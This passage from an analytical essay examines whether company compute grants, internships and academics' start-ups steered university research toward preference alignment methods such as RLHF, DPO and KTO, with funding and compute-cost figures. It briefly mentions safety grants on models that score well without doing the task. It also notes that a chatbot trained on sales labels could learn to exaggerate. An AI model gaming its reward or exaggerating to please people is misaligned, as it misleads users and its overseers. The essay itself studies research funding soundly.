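Professors usually apply for a compute grant by sending a company a proposal of a few pages, and they hear back in a few weeks or months. Winners get credits to spend on processors or models, and they do the research at their university. Unlike interns, they can study anything the company agrees to support.

A grant can still affect the choice of topic in four ways. Suppose Ana, the imaginary robotics student, wanted computing credits for her work on DPO. She might rewrite her project to match the company's list of topics. The credits would probably work on only one company's chips or models, which suit some experiments better than others. She would have to accept conditions on how she used the credits and what she reported back. The size of the award would determine whether she could train a model or only test an existing one.

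Ana got her computing time a year after she started working on DPO, so the award can't explain her choice. The call for proposals could explain it if she read it before she started, and it could also have influenced applicants who didn't get a grant.

### What companies offered to pay for

Microsoft Bing's *Tapping into Large Language Models with Microsoft's Turing Academic Program* reports that Microsoft was already giving academics access to large models in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, because university teams couldn't build their own. Microsoft's *AI for all* reports that in April 2023 the company started a bigger program, which supported 200 projects in 15 countries.

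One of the three goals in Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* was to "align AI with shared human goals, values, and preferences". Microsoft used this phrase to cover much more than preference alignment. *AFMR Responsible AI* describes the projects under this goal as work on safety, misinformation, auditing and protection against attacks. *Accelerate Foundation Models Research* (2023) suggested 13 research questions for the autumn 2023 round, and only one, on how models could keep learning from human feedback, came close to RLHF.

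Applicants had 19 days to respond to that call. Few people can plan a project on an unfamiliar topic that quickly, so most probably proposed something they were already doing or had been meaning to do. If so, the funder was mostly selecting from academics' existing interests, not changing what they studied.

OpenAI has asked for research on human preferences more directly. It lists alignment among the areas of interest for its *Researcher Access Program*, which reopened on 3 February 2025 after some changes, and asks how to bring a model's objective closer to human preferences, for example by fine-tuning. Its *Sharing & publication policy* has almost the same list. The policy's suggested wording for authors who write with AI still mentions GPT-3, so OpenAI probably wanted this research before ChatGPT existed.

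The clearest attempt to steer research came on 14 December 2023, when OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, offered $10 million for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. In *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI says it is looking for people who have never worked on alignment. But it wanted them to work on something other than RLHF, because RLHF relies on people to judge a model's answers, and nobody could reliably judge a million lines of complicated code from a superhuman model.

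OpenAI therefore asked for research on using other AI systems to help oversee such models, on how models work internally, and on whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker supervisor. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who helped organize the grants, wrote in For Our Posterity's *Superalignment Fast Grants* (2023) that RLHF "works great for today's models". A student who took up a variant of DPO to win a grant would have misread the call. The smallest grant was $100,000, so OpenAI can't have made more than 100 grants.

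Amazon came to post-training later. It announced Build on Trainium, a $110 million program named after its AI chip, on 12 November 2024, as Aimuengheuwa reported in *Amazon Invests $110 Million in University-Led AI Research* (2024). In spring 2025, Amazon Science's *Build on Trainium call for proposals* (2025) gave post-training one line in a long list and emphasized GRPO, an algorithm for training reasoning. The autumn call, Amazon Science's *Build on Trainium* (2025), was about responsible AI and included reward models and learning from preferences. The spring 2026 call, Amazon Science's *Build on Trainium* (2026), was entirely about post-training and included preference optimization and RLHF in its definition of the subject.

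The autumn 2025 awards show that a list of topics can leave researchers considerable freedom. Of the 34 project titles in Amazon Science's *34 Amazon Research Awards Build on Trainium recipients announced*, only four mention alignment or preferences, and one of those four projects uses preference optimization to make a model forget things it has memorized. The other 30 include work on privacy, rare languages, image editing and simulated car crashes.

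NVIDIA, which makes most of the processors that academics use for AI, put "alignment" in the name of a grant category. Oregon State University's *NVIDIA Academic Grant Program* lists "generative AI alignment and inference" as new in the call that closed on 30 June 2025. Sorbonne University's *NVIDIA Academic Grant Program* (2025) says the category covers customizing models, making them explainable and reliable, running them efficiently, combining several of them, and letting them look up documents before they answer. The description doesn't mention human preferences.

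The awards in this category were also small. For the round that closed on 31 December 2025, Technion's *NVIDIA Academic Grant Program* lists one DGX Spark, a desktop computer, for alignment and inference, and up to 32,000 hours on A100 processors for training and developing models.

By March 2026 the word was no longer in the title. NVIDIA's *Call for Proposals* for "AI Inference, Agents, and Systems Software" covers many of the same topics and mentions alignment techniques once, under safety, security and privacy. Post-training is in the other category, "AI Training and Model Development". NVIDIA's *Call for Proposals* for that category asks for better performance on particular tasks and suggests hardware design, agents and mathematical reasoning.

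| Program | Began | Award | Closest topic to preference alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, foundation models | April 2023 | Up to $20,000 in the autumn 2023 round | Learning from human feedback |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | December 2023 | $100,000 to $2 million, or $150,000 for a graduate student | Overseeing models that people can't judge |
| Amazon, Build on Trainium | November 2024 | Up to $50,000, or up to $250,000 and beyond | Reward models and preference optimization |
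| OpenAI, Researcher Access | Reopened February 2025 | Up to $1,000 | Fine-tuning toward human preferences |
| NVIDIA, generative AI | By June 2025 | Up to 32,000 A100-hours in late 2025 | Post-training for particular tasks |
| Thinking Machines, Tinker | Late 2025 | $250 per student, $5,000 and up for research, up to $50,000 for safety | Models that exploit flaws in their rewards |

Most of these programs began after many academics were already writing about preference alignment. The themes also changed quickly. Amazon had three in little more than a year, and Microsoft has closed its program and moved on to AI agents. A PhD takes about five years, so a student who followed these themes would have had to change topic several times.

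### Credits for one company's product

Amazon's chip, Trainium, matters more than its list of topics. Software written for NVIDIA's processors has to be adapted to run on Trainium, and Amazon wants academics to write code that makes the chip more useful. Nearly every topic in the spring 2026 call includes the words "on Trainium". For example, Amazon wants reward models that run efficiently alongside the model they are training, and research on how to divide a budget between instruction tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning, given Trainium's cost relative to rival chips.

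A professor studying whose preferences a chatbot should follow could still apply. But Amazon scores proposals partly on whether the applicant intends to explore its chips, so a proposal about computer memory would score better. Amazon also points out that few researchers have published on such hardware, which leaves more room for new papers.

*Build on Trainium*, an Amazon Web Services page about the company's Trainium chip, gives testimonials from six universities. A group at Carnegie Mellon sped up a central calculation in language models, one at Berkeley is looking for faster ways to run programs on the chip, one at UCLA simulates quantum circuits, and one at MIT trains models to read ultrasound scans. None of the six mentions human preferences. Amazon presumably chose these examples to advertise the chip, so they aren't a fair sample, but they suggest that the hardware shaped the research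 questions. A DPO paper from this program could be counted as preference alignment research even if it was really about moving data around a chip.

NVIDIA's processors change academics' work less, because most AI researchers already use them. Since March 2026, however, NVIDIA has required projects that use AI models to include its own, such as Nemotron, "wherever possible". A researcher who had built a project on Meta's Llama would have to adapt it or explain why not. NVIDIA's *Academic Grant Program* lists lack of experience with the company's technology among the reasons for turning proposals down.

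Credits for closed models limit research differently, by restricting how researchers can train the model. A researcher who wants to improve DPO has to rewrite its loss function and change the model's weights. In autumn 2023, Microsoft let grant winners send prompts to GPT-4 but not fine-tune it. They could fine-tune GPT-3 through Microsoft's service or use Llama 2, but only Llama 2, whose weights were public, would have let them try a new loss function.

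Access to a closed model can still help with preference research, because the model can replace the people who compare answers. A team at Hugging Face (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) used DPO to train a chatbot called Zephyr on answers that GPT-4 had graded. Their paper, *Zephyr*, describes a public dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from different models. For each prompt, the team paired the highest-graded answer with one of the other three, and they paid no human annotators. A student could use a small grant of model credits to produce this kind of data, but the credits would not provide the processors to train on it.

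OpenAI has since become more generous with access but hasn't released the weights of its leading models. In July 2026 it offered 100,000 academics a year of ChatGPT access roughly equivalent to a $200-a-month subscription, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*. Each academic's access is worth about $2,400, more than twice the largest award from the Researcher Access Program. OpenAI said it didn't want to decide which scientific problems deserved attention. The offer is for mathematics and the sciences in general, and Axios notes that it doesn't give people who study AI the weights and training data they have asked for.

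A grant of Tinker credits comes close to deciding a researcher's method. Thinking Machines, an AI company, sells Tinker as a service for further training of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Almost any research done with the credits is therefore post-training of some kind, whatever its subject. One of the first grants listed in Thinking Machines' *Tinker* went to a Stanford laboratory that fine-tunes models for chemistry.

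Thinking Machines added grants specifically for safety in 2026, shortly after releasing the weights of two of its own models. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* suggests research on safeguards that survive later training, on models that learn to score well without doing the task, and on how much harm someone could do with a downloaded model. Academics had already studied all of these topics. A company that plans to keep releasing its models also needs to understand them, so the same project can serve both academics and the company.

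### What recipients owe the donor

Companies that give compute seem to have less control over publication than companies that employ interns. None of Amazon's three calls requires researchers to get its approval before publishing. According to University at Albany's *Amazon Science*, Amazon keeps no intellectual property rights and encourages researchers to publish. Amazon describes its awards as unrestricted gifts, though Amazon credits can only be spent at Amazon. Winners tell Amazon about their papers and talks, report on their progress, and have a contact at the company who offers advice.

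In its calls for proposals, Amazon lets applicants either describe what they will release or state that they won't release anything, although it favors those who want to release something. CIO Dive made this condition sound stricter than it is by reporting that participants would make all their advances open source.

NVIDIA asks grant winners to acknowledge its support, explain how its hardware and software contributed, and record their publications on its website. Failing to do so counts against them when they next apply. This gives a laboratory that depends on donated processors a reason to keep NVIDIA happy, but a paper criticizing NVIDIA's Nemotron models could still meet all three requirements.

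OpenAI's conditions matter most to people who try to break its models. It welcomes papers, including those about weaknesses, but asks researchers to report security problems immediately and says it may act to protect its users when a paper concerns misuse. Researchers also have to follow its usage policies, and those who think OpenAI suspended them by mistake can appeal. These rules won't affect a student who compares loss functions, but they could affect one who tests whether a model will explain how to make a weapon, even though OpenAI lists misuse among the subjects it wants people to study. If the rules affect topic choice at all, they make preference alignment the less risky option.

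### How far 32,000 hours go

Zephyr's training shows how little DPO can cost. Tunstall and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model by Mistral and used 16 A100 processors. Their experiments typically took two to four hours, or 32 to 64 processor-hours each. NVIDIA's award of 32,000 A100-hours would therefore pay for

$$\frac{32{,}000}{64} = 500 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{32{,}000}{32} = 1{,}000$$

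such runs. The processors in the award have half as much memory as Zephyr's, so the real number might be lower. Still, one of these runs produced a model that beat Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

A paper takes more than one run, though. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) adds up all the computing behind Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Experiments and failed attempts took 97.1% of the processor time spent on DPO, or about 34 hours for every hour of final training. At that rate, a project with a 64-hour final run would need about 2,200 hours in all, and the award would cover 14 projects instead of 500 runs. A university team would probably need fewer experiments than a team preparing several models for release.

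Reinforcement learning takes far more compute than DPO because the model has to generate new answers throughout training. For the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, DPO took 286 hours on H100s, a newer NVIDIA processor, and reinforcement learning took 9,760 hours.

Other projects show the range. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) trained models of about Zephyr's size with reinforcement learning on four processors. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the total compute for a reinforcement learning project, including preliminary and failed runs. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) ran DPO many times on models of different sizes to see how the best settings change. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) includes one very long run on an 8-billion-parameter model to test whether shorter runs could predict its result.

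| Work | Processor-hours | How much of it 32,000 hours would cover | Time on four processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO run (Tunstall and colleagues) | 32–64 | 500 to 1,000 runs | 8–16 hours |
| One reinforcement learning run (*Context-Aware RL*) | 240–288 | 111 to 133 runs | About 3 days |
| A reinforcement learning project (*Vector Policy Optimization*) | About 4,500 | 7 projects | 47 days |
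| Reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters (Morrison and colleagues) | 9,760 | 3 times | 102 days |
| A large study of DPO settings (*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*) | About 11,800 | 2.7 studies | 123 days |
| Reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters (Morrison and colleagues) | 95,900 | A third | 2.7 years |
| One very long run (*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute*) | 100,000 | A third | 2.9 years |

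The table counts all processors as equal. Most of these projects used processors newer than the A100, so the award would cover even less of the compute-heavy work than the table shows.

The last column suggests that credits matter most for mid-sized projects. A typical academic could use about four processors in 2024. With enough memory, these would finish a DPO run like Zephyr's overnight, so a grant would mainly save waiting or let a student try more settings. A project of several thousand processor-hours may not happen at all without credits, since few students can occupy their group's processors for three months. The largest runs are out of reach even with a grant.

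A grant that provides enough hours can still rule out work that needs many processors at once. NVIDIA's 2026 awards offered up to 30,000 hours on H100s but let winners use only eight at a time, and the hours expired after six months. A winner would have to keep all eight running for 156 days to use every hour. The Allen Institute for AI used 256 processors at once to train the largest Tülu 3 model, and *Tulu 3* (2024) says the institute still ended reinforcement learning early because it was short of computing power.

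Academics with a few good processors therefore didn't need a company's help to take up DPO, and those with none needed only a little. AWS's general *Research credits* program gives students up to $5,000, which pays for at least 39 runs like Zephyr's if an A100 rents for about $2 an hour. Grants are more likely to have influenced who moved on to reinforcement learning for reasoning, which costs more and gets more emphasis in Amazon's calls.

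### From a grant to a class at Duke

Teaching grants can reach students before they have chosen a research topic. Bhuwan Dhingra, an assistant professor at Duke University, received Tinker credits from Thinking Machines for CS 572, his course on natural language processing. Duke's *New Grant Funds Hands-On Experience with Large Language Models at Duke* says students will use the credits to practice post-training in their final projects.

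The company offers $250 per student, which it considers enough for a whole course. At $2 an hour, $250 would rent an A100 for 125 hours, enough for two to four runs like Zephyr's. Tinker has its own prices, so this is only a rough guide, but each student could probably train a small model and start over once or twice.

A student who had never trained a language model could finish the course with a working one and some idea of what went wrong while training it. The project might grow into a paper or give the student something to show an employer. Duke presents the course as experience with the tools that industry uses. Thinking Machines gets students who know how to use its product.

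Whether the grant steered anyone depends on what the students would have done otherwise. Instructors apply for these grants, so Dhingra may already have planned to teach post-training and found someone to pay for it. Without the credits, students might have done the same projects on smaller models, or spent the time testing finished chatbots. One could compare the subsequent research of students who took CS 572 before the grant with that of students who took it after, but the second group has barely had time to start.

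The other early teaching grants also went to courses that suited Tinker. Diyi Yang's class at Stanford used it to compare ways of training models to match a user's writing style, a task close to preference alignment. At Carnegie Mellon, Aviral Kumar and Katerina Fragkiadaki planned to use it for projects in their deep reinforcement learning course. In both cases, the grants probably changed how students did their projects more than what the course covered.

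### Asking for what companies neglect

Julian Togelius of New York University, who once co-wrote a tongue-in-cheek paper about how little computing power academics have, welcomed Amazon's $110 million. But he said in NYU's *Amazon Puts $110M Into Academic Generative AI Research* that academics need to "double down on the weirdness" and look for research that large companies avoid because it is too narrow, too experimental or hard to sell to investors.

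By that standard, preference alignment was a poor choice in 2023, when companies were setting up whole teams to work on it. The advice is also hard to follow with a company's money, since the company chooses which proposals to fund. Several programs allow unusual ideas, though the company still judges whether they are better than the topics it listed. Amazon's spring 2025 call asked applicants to address the listed topics "unless you know better ones", and Thinking Machines says it left its list of safety topics incomplete on purpose.

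Amazon's 34 projects are a small test of whether academics settled for post-training because they couldn't afford pre-training. Three of the titles mention pre-training, almost as many as mention alignment or preferences. But Amazon had asked for models in neglected languages, which explains at least one of the three. Its announcement also doesn't cover the winners' earlier research topics or the unsuccessful applicants.

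Researchers can test an unusual idea on four processors without a company's compute grant, but unusual ideas that need thousands of processor hours are harder to fund. Those ideas are the best argument for public computing. In January 2024, the US government began a pilot of a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) to give researchers computing power without making them depend on one company's priorities. A public program has priorities too, but they don't include promoting a company's chips or improving its chatbot.

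The pilot does, however, rely on companies for some of its resources. Microsoft promised it $20 million in Azure cloud credits and access to leading models, including OpenAI's (TechPowerUp, 2024). Researchers who get those credits don't have to choose a topic from a Microsoft list, but they do have to run their experiments on Azure.

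## Did academics' start-ups bring company priorities into the university?

A company that offers jobs and internships or donates compute is separate from the university, and an academic can ignore its priorities. An academic's start-up can remove that separation, because the professor who suggests a student's thesis topic may also own part of the company that could sell the result.

Suppose a professor stays at the university while founding a company that sells chatbots to banks. The professor might assign a student thesis problems that came from a customer. The student might also hear about those problems while working at the company two days a week. Investors would want results that banks will pay for, so the professor would have less time for students with other interests. If the company raised a lot of money, students in the lab next door would hear about it.

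The adviser might instead carry on with the same research as before. A spin-off is a company that academics set up to sell something that grew out of their research, so the fact that the research came first proves little. What the founders' groups studied after setting up the company is better evidence.

Few professors start companies. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2022) searched LinkedIn for AI professors at North American universities who had taken outside jobs. They found 211 between 2004 and 2018, of whom 149 joined companies and 62 founded start-ups. Seventy of the 211 kept a university post and so could bring a company's priorities back to their students. The search probably missed some, since it covered about 71% of AI professors at the four universities where Gofman and Jin checked it. Departures rose from one in 2004 to 40 in 2018.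 The professors' start-ups raised $23 million on average in less than two years, so founders had much to gain well before ChatGPT.

### Berkeley's RLHF theory and a cybersecurity company

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Berkeley PhD student Banghua Zhu and Berkeley professors Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao set out to explain why the method behind ChatGPT worked. The US National Science Foundation supported their paper, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023).

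Zhu and colleagues proved that a reward model can be accurate on the kinds of answers people have compared and still be a bad guide for choosing answers. A language model that always picks the highest-scoring answer may choose a kind that rarely appears in the data, where the scores are unreliable, and in some cases no amount of extra data fixes this. The remedy is pessimism, which means lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers. OpenAI's labelers had ranked several answers at a time, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, so four answers gave six pairs. Zhu and colleagues also showed that fitting the reward model to the whole ranking uses the data more efficiently.

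Eight months later, Nexusflow announced that it had raised $10.6 million from investors led by Point72 Ventures. Its founders were Jiao, fellow Berkeley professor Kurt Keutzer, and Jian Zhang, who came from industry. According to BigDATAwire (2023), the two professors founded it while working at Berkeley's AI laboratory. The company was selling an assistant for cybersecurity teams that combined information from different sources and software tools, and promised it would cost much less than GPT-4.

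In November 2023 the group released a chatbot, not the cybersecurity papers one would expect if Nexusflow had redirected Jiao's research. In *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues describe training a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on answers that GPT-4 had ranked. It scored 8.09 on MT-Bench, up from 7.81 for the model they started from, and they knew of no model with a higher score except OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. They published the data under a Berkeley name, restricted the release to noncommercial use, and didn't mention Nexusflow in their acknowledgments.

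Nexusflow is credited in the next two releases. In *Starling-RM-34B*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues present a larger reward model by the same five people, fitted to whole rankings as the January 2023 theory recommends. It picked the better answer 76.7% of the time on average across three tests, compared with 73.8% for the smaller model. This time they thank Nexusflow for help with computing power "which made these efforts possible". In *Starling-LM-7B-beta*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues describe the next chatbot and name its developer as "The Nexusflow Team", which consists of the original five and three others, including Zhang.

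The credit moved from Berkeley to Nexusflow, but the subject and most of the people stayed the same. The company seems to have moved toward its founder's research, and it paid for a bigger version of work the group had already begun. That support may still have affected what the group studied, because without the processors it might have dropped RLHF for research that needed less computing power.

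The paper mentions ChatGPT, which is a simpler explanation for its timing than a plan to attract investors. Jiao could have been planning a company in January 2023 and chosen RLHF with investors in mind, but proofs about how fast an estimator converges would be an odd way to attract them. Jordan, who worked on the same topic, isn't among the founders Nexusflow names.

Zhu and Jiao later joined NVIDIA. In Jiang's *Nvidia taps 2 young Chinese AI experts to strengthen research*, Zhu lists post-training first among the subjects they would work on there. Zhu had also been an assistant professor at the University of Washington since September 2024, so students at another university could learn post-training from someone with a company job.

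### A method for companies without preference pairs

Contextual AI, which builds language models for businesses, is a better test because the company existed before the research. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists authors from Stanford and the company. Kawin Ethayarajh was at Stanford and did the work as an intern at Contextual AI. Dan Jurafsky was at Stanford, two others worked for the company, and Douwe Kiela, who co-founded it, was affiliated with both.

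Where DPO learns from preference pairs, Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only one answer and a label that marks it as good or bad. The name refers to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and usually feel losses more strongly. For each labeled answer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big)\big] & \text{if the answer is bad} \end{cases} \qquad r_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

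The symbols $\sigma$, $\beta$, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ mean the same as in DPO. The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from the frozen copy. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad answers count.

With $\beta = 0.5$ and both weights equal to 1, $r_\theta$ and $z_0$ are both zero before training, and every answer has a loss of 0.5. If the model doubles the probability of a good answer from 0.10 to 0.20 without drifting overall, $r_\theta$ is 0.693 and the loss falls to 0.414. If it doubles that probability by changing its behavior so much that $z_0$ also reaches 0.693, the loss returns to 0.5, so the model has to learn what made the answer good to reduce the loss.

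In *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, an announcement on Contextual AI's website, Ethayarajh gives a commercial reason for wanting such a method. Ethayarajh argues that DPO had made alignment simple enough for outsiders, which left data as the bottleneck. Asking a professional to judge which of two answers better describes the Italian economy is expensive, but every company has records of customer conversations that it can label "sale made" or "no sale made". The announcement ends with an invitation for companies to ask about a custom model. Contextual AI's chief technology officer made the same case at NVIDIA's conference in March 2024, according to NVIDIA's *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment With KTO* (2024).

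The method can also handle lopsided labels. Public data didn't require this, but sales records would, since most sales conversations presumably fail. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting the labels to compensate, so that with one good answer for every ten bad ones, each good answer counts 10 to 15 times as much as a bad one. In one experiment they threw away 90% of the good answers, and KTO still did better than DPO.

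University researchers who had only the standard academic datasets would have had little reason to want a method like KTO, which doesn't need paired answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that those datasets already came in pairs because the best methods used pairs. To test KTO, they had to split the pairs and label the preferred answer good and the other bad, discarding the information about which answers had been compared.

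The same idea could also have come from research. One of the datasets, Stanford Human Preferences, comes from work by Ethayarajh and others that the paper dates to 2022, so the intern probably knew the field before arriving. Other researchers had trained language models on good-or-bad signals in 2019, and search and recommendation systems had long relied on such signals. The paper also reports that a version of PPO with fixed rewards of +1 and −1 matched DPO on all but the largest model, and presents this as the reason to think that simple labels might be enough. Papers often present discoveries in a tidier order than they happened, so this doesn't show whether the result or the customers came first.

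Company demand most likely influenced which question Ethayarajh asked within a subject Ethayarajh had already chosen. That is steering, but less of it than moving someone from robots to RLHF. The prospect theory and the proofs about DPO look like academic interests, since no customer had asked for them.

KTO worked well in tests, even without the kind of data it was meant for. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, switching from DPO to KTO raised one model's score from 40.0 to 53.5. In another test, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one answer per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%. GPT-4 chose the resulting model's answers over the reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Ethayarajh and colleagues think DPO should do better when preference pairs are consistent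 and contain few mistakes.

All these experiments used public datasets, so they don't show whether a company could improve a model with its sales records. Sales are also unreliable labels, because a customer may buy after the chatbot gives a clear answer or after it exaggerates. KTO would reward both, so a company that trained on sales could easily end up with a chatbot that exaggerates more.

Researchers then took up the method, which Contextual AI had wanted for its customers, for unrelated problems, much as companies had taken up DPO from a university. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applied it to models that don't write one word at a time, and recommends it where feedback is scarce or lopsided. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it for programming, where running the code can supply the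 label. Contextual AI had helped by publishing its code and 56 trained models for researchers.

### From a student project to a $3.1 billion company

Chatbot Arena started at Berkeley in 2023 and became a company, Arena, which says the project began as "a PhD research experiment". Visitors to the website compared two models' answers and voted for the better one, and the project used the votes to rank the models. Each vote is a preference pair, the kind of data RLHF uses, though the project collected votes mainly to measure models rather than train them.

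Companies supported Chatbot Arena from early on. All Global News' *AI Benchmarking Platform Chatbot Arena Launches New Company* reports that the project ran on grants and donations, and names Google's Kaggle, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the cloud company Together AI as supporters. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave it access to models. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025) reports that the founders announced a company in April 2025 to raise the money they needed for improvements. LMArena, as the company was then called, announced its first investment a month later. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) give the figures for the later rounds.

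| Date | Amount raised | Lead investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | Andreessen Horowitz and UC Investments | About $600 million |
| January 2026 | $150 million | Felicis and UC Investments | $1.7 billion |
| October 2026 | $200 million | Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures | $3.1 billion |

The University of California, which includes Berkeley, employs one of the founders, Ion Stoica. It also profits if his company does well, through UC Investments, which manages the university's money. Nothing suggests that the university has told anyone what to study, but a department that discouraged a professor from putting a company's needs first would now be acting against the university's financial interest.

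The project was about two years old when it became a company, so the company can't be why Stoica's students started studying human preferences, but it could affect how they study them. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 selling evaluations was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Founders of such a company have more reason to make votes reliable than to ask whether votes are the wrong thing to measure. In its 2025 announcement, LMArena promised to keep funding basic research and pointed to Style Control, a feature that shows how people's preferences change once it discounts style and formatting. Style Control draws attention to a weakness of the votes, but it also improves the product.

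By October 2026 the company had moved beyond human preferences to measuring whether models get facts right and how well they work as agents. It also released an "Alignment Index", intended to measure how AI departs from human values in real use. Customers may have asked for these changes, or the founders may have followed the rest of the industry, which was already moving away from preferences. If Stoica's students at Berkeley made the same shift only after the company did, and similar groups elsewhere didn't make it, that would be a sign that the company had redirected the students' research.

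Chatbot Arena probably influenced other people's research more than its founders' own. In *Investing in LMArena*, Midha (2025) says that leading laboratories release models there to find out whether they work. Midha's firm had just invested, so this is partly advertising. But because the ranking depends on people's votes, anyone who wants a high place has a reason to study preference alignment, and this was already true when Chatbot Arena was a university project.

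Starling's developers, for example, used data from Chatbot Arena's organizers, put the model on the site, and tested the larger reward model against visitors' votes. Wei-Lin Chiang, one of LMArena's founders, commented on the first version and joined the team for the later chatbot. Because the two Berkeley companies shared people and data, they shouldn't count as independent cases.

### What students lose when professors leave

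A professor who leaves a university to found a company can't assign thesis topics there. Gofman and Jin studied how such departures affect students. They followed 504 people who graduated from 84 North American universities between 2010 and 2018 and then founded AI companies, and compared the number of founders from each university with the share of its AI professors who had left, wholly or partly, in the years before.

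Nearly 5% fewer graduates founded AI start-ups when departures of tenured professors four to six years before graduation were one standard deviation higher. Those who did raised about 20% less early funding, or $1.66 million. Departures in the three years before graduation had no significant effect, nor did departures of untenured professors. Since most of the affected students hadn't enrolled when the professors left, Gofman and Jin conclude that these students missed out on specialist knowledge. They found no such effect on other information technology start-ups, so a general decline at those universities is an unlikely explanation.

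The study measures companies and money, not what anyone researched, and the graduates it covers left university at least four years before ChatGPT came out. It is still relevant because it suggests that students can do much more with a subject when a senior professor is there to teach it. If that also holds for post-training, the next students will find the subject harder to take up when a founder leaves the university for good than when the founder keeps a post there, as Stoica did, and passes the subject on.

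Gofman and Jin found that students founded about as many companies whether or not their professors' start-ups had recently raised a lot of money. This is weak evidence against the idea that Ana's neighbors would rush to copy her adviser. But changing a thesis topic is much easier than founding a company, so students might have changed topics without founding companies.

### Did the companies follow the research or redirect it?

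The Berkeley groups chose their research subjects before their companies existed, and Nexusflow's founder kept working on his even though the company first sold something else. Contextual AI's needs influenced KTO, but the student who developed the method was an intern there, so the influence may have come more through the internship than through Kiela's post at Stanford. The company could have taken on the same intern and suggested the same problem even if Kiela had held no university post.

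These cases favor the view that companies follow academic research, partly because of how the cases became known. People notice a start-up when its founders' research was already good. A professor who dropped promising research to solve customers' problems might have published little since, or only papers that nobody connects with the company. Most of the histories also come from companies' own announcements, and a company that wants to seem scientific has good reason to stress its university origins.

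A fairer study would start with all the professors who founded AI companies in a given year, including those whose companies failed, and match each with a professor who had published on the same topics but had not founded a company. It would then compare the research topics of students who joined the two groups afterward. Students who had already joined would be less useful, since they chose their adviser before the company could have influenced them.

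## How much of the shift in topics can be attributed to the four channels?

Company demand influenced some research projects, such as KTO, but a few projects can't show how much of the surge it caused. Four tests can help show that: whether each channel opened before the surge began, whether academics with company ties changed topic more than those without, whether the topics companies wanted grew faster than equally new topics they didn't want, and who left those topics when demand changed in 2025.

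### Which channels opened early enough?

Berkeley's paper on the theory of RLHF appeared in January 2023 and DPO in May, and Lambert saw the number of RLHF preprints rise from August. If a paper takes about six months, researchers chose the topics of the August preprints around February 2023.

| Channel | Early signs of demand for preference research | Could it have begun the surge? |
|---|---|---|
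| Hiring | Companies set up RLHF teams during 2023 | Yes |
| Internships and joint papers | Internships were already common, but the joint share of AI papers stayed flat | Possibly, for a minority |
| Compute grants | Microsoft's program started in April 2023, most others from December 2023 | Hardly |
| Start-ups | Nexusflow announced its funding in September 2023, LMArena its company in April 2025 | No |

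Compute grants and start-ups opened too late to have been the main trigger of the surge, but they could still have kept it going. Silva's count of safety papers rose by 420 in 2024 and by 702 in 2025, when all four channels were open. The opening dates are little help in estimating how many of the later papers these two channels account for.

Hiring passes the test, but so does the release of ChatGPT, which set off the hiring. In September 2023, four Stanford researchers were planning a study of how academics react to company announcements. *How do AI private sector innovations affect the direction of academic research* (Codreanu, Aguilar and colleagues, 2023) reported that the number of AI preprints hadn't changed dramatically right after key advances, with only subtler changes in the trend. It counted all AI papers, though, so it could easily have missed a jump in a subject as small as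 preference alignment.

### Did academics with company ties shift more?

No published study seems to have made this comparison for preference alignment. In the closest one, Strauss and colleagues compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

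"Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research" draws on papers from OpenAlex, an open database of publications, dated January 2020 to March 2025, whose titles or abstracts included terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so the study added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, for a total of 9,439 papers on generative AI. Filtering for words such as "safety", "bias" and "testing" removed about half of them, and a language model then rejected most of the rest, which left 1,178 safety and reliability papers.

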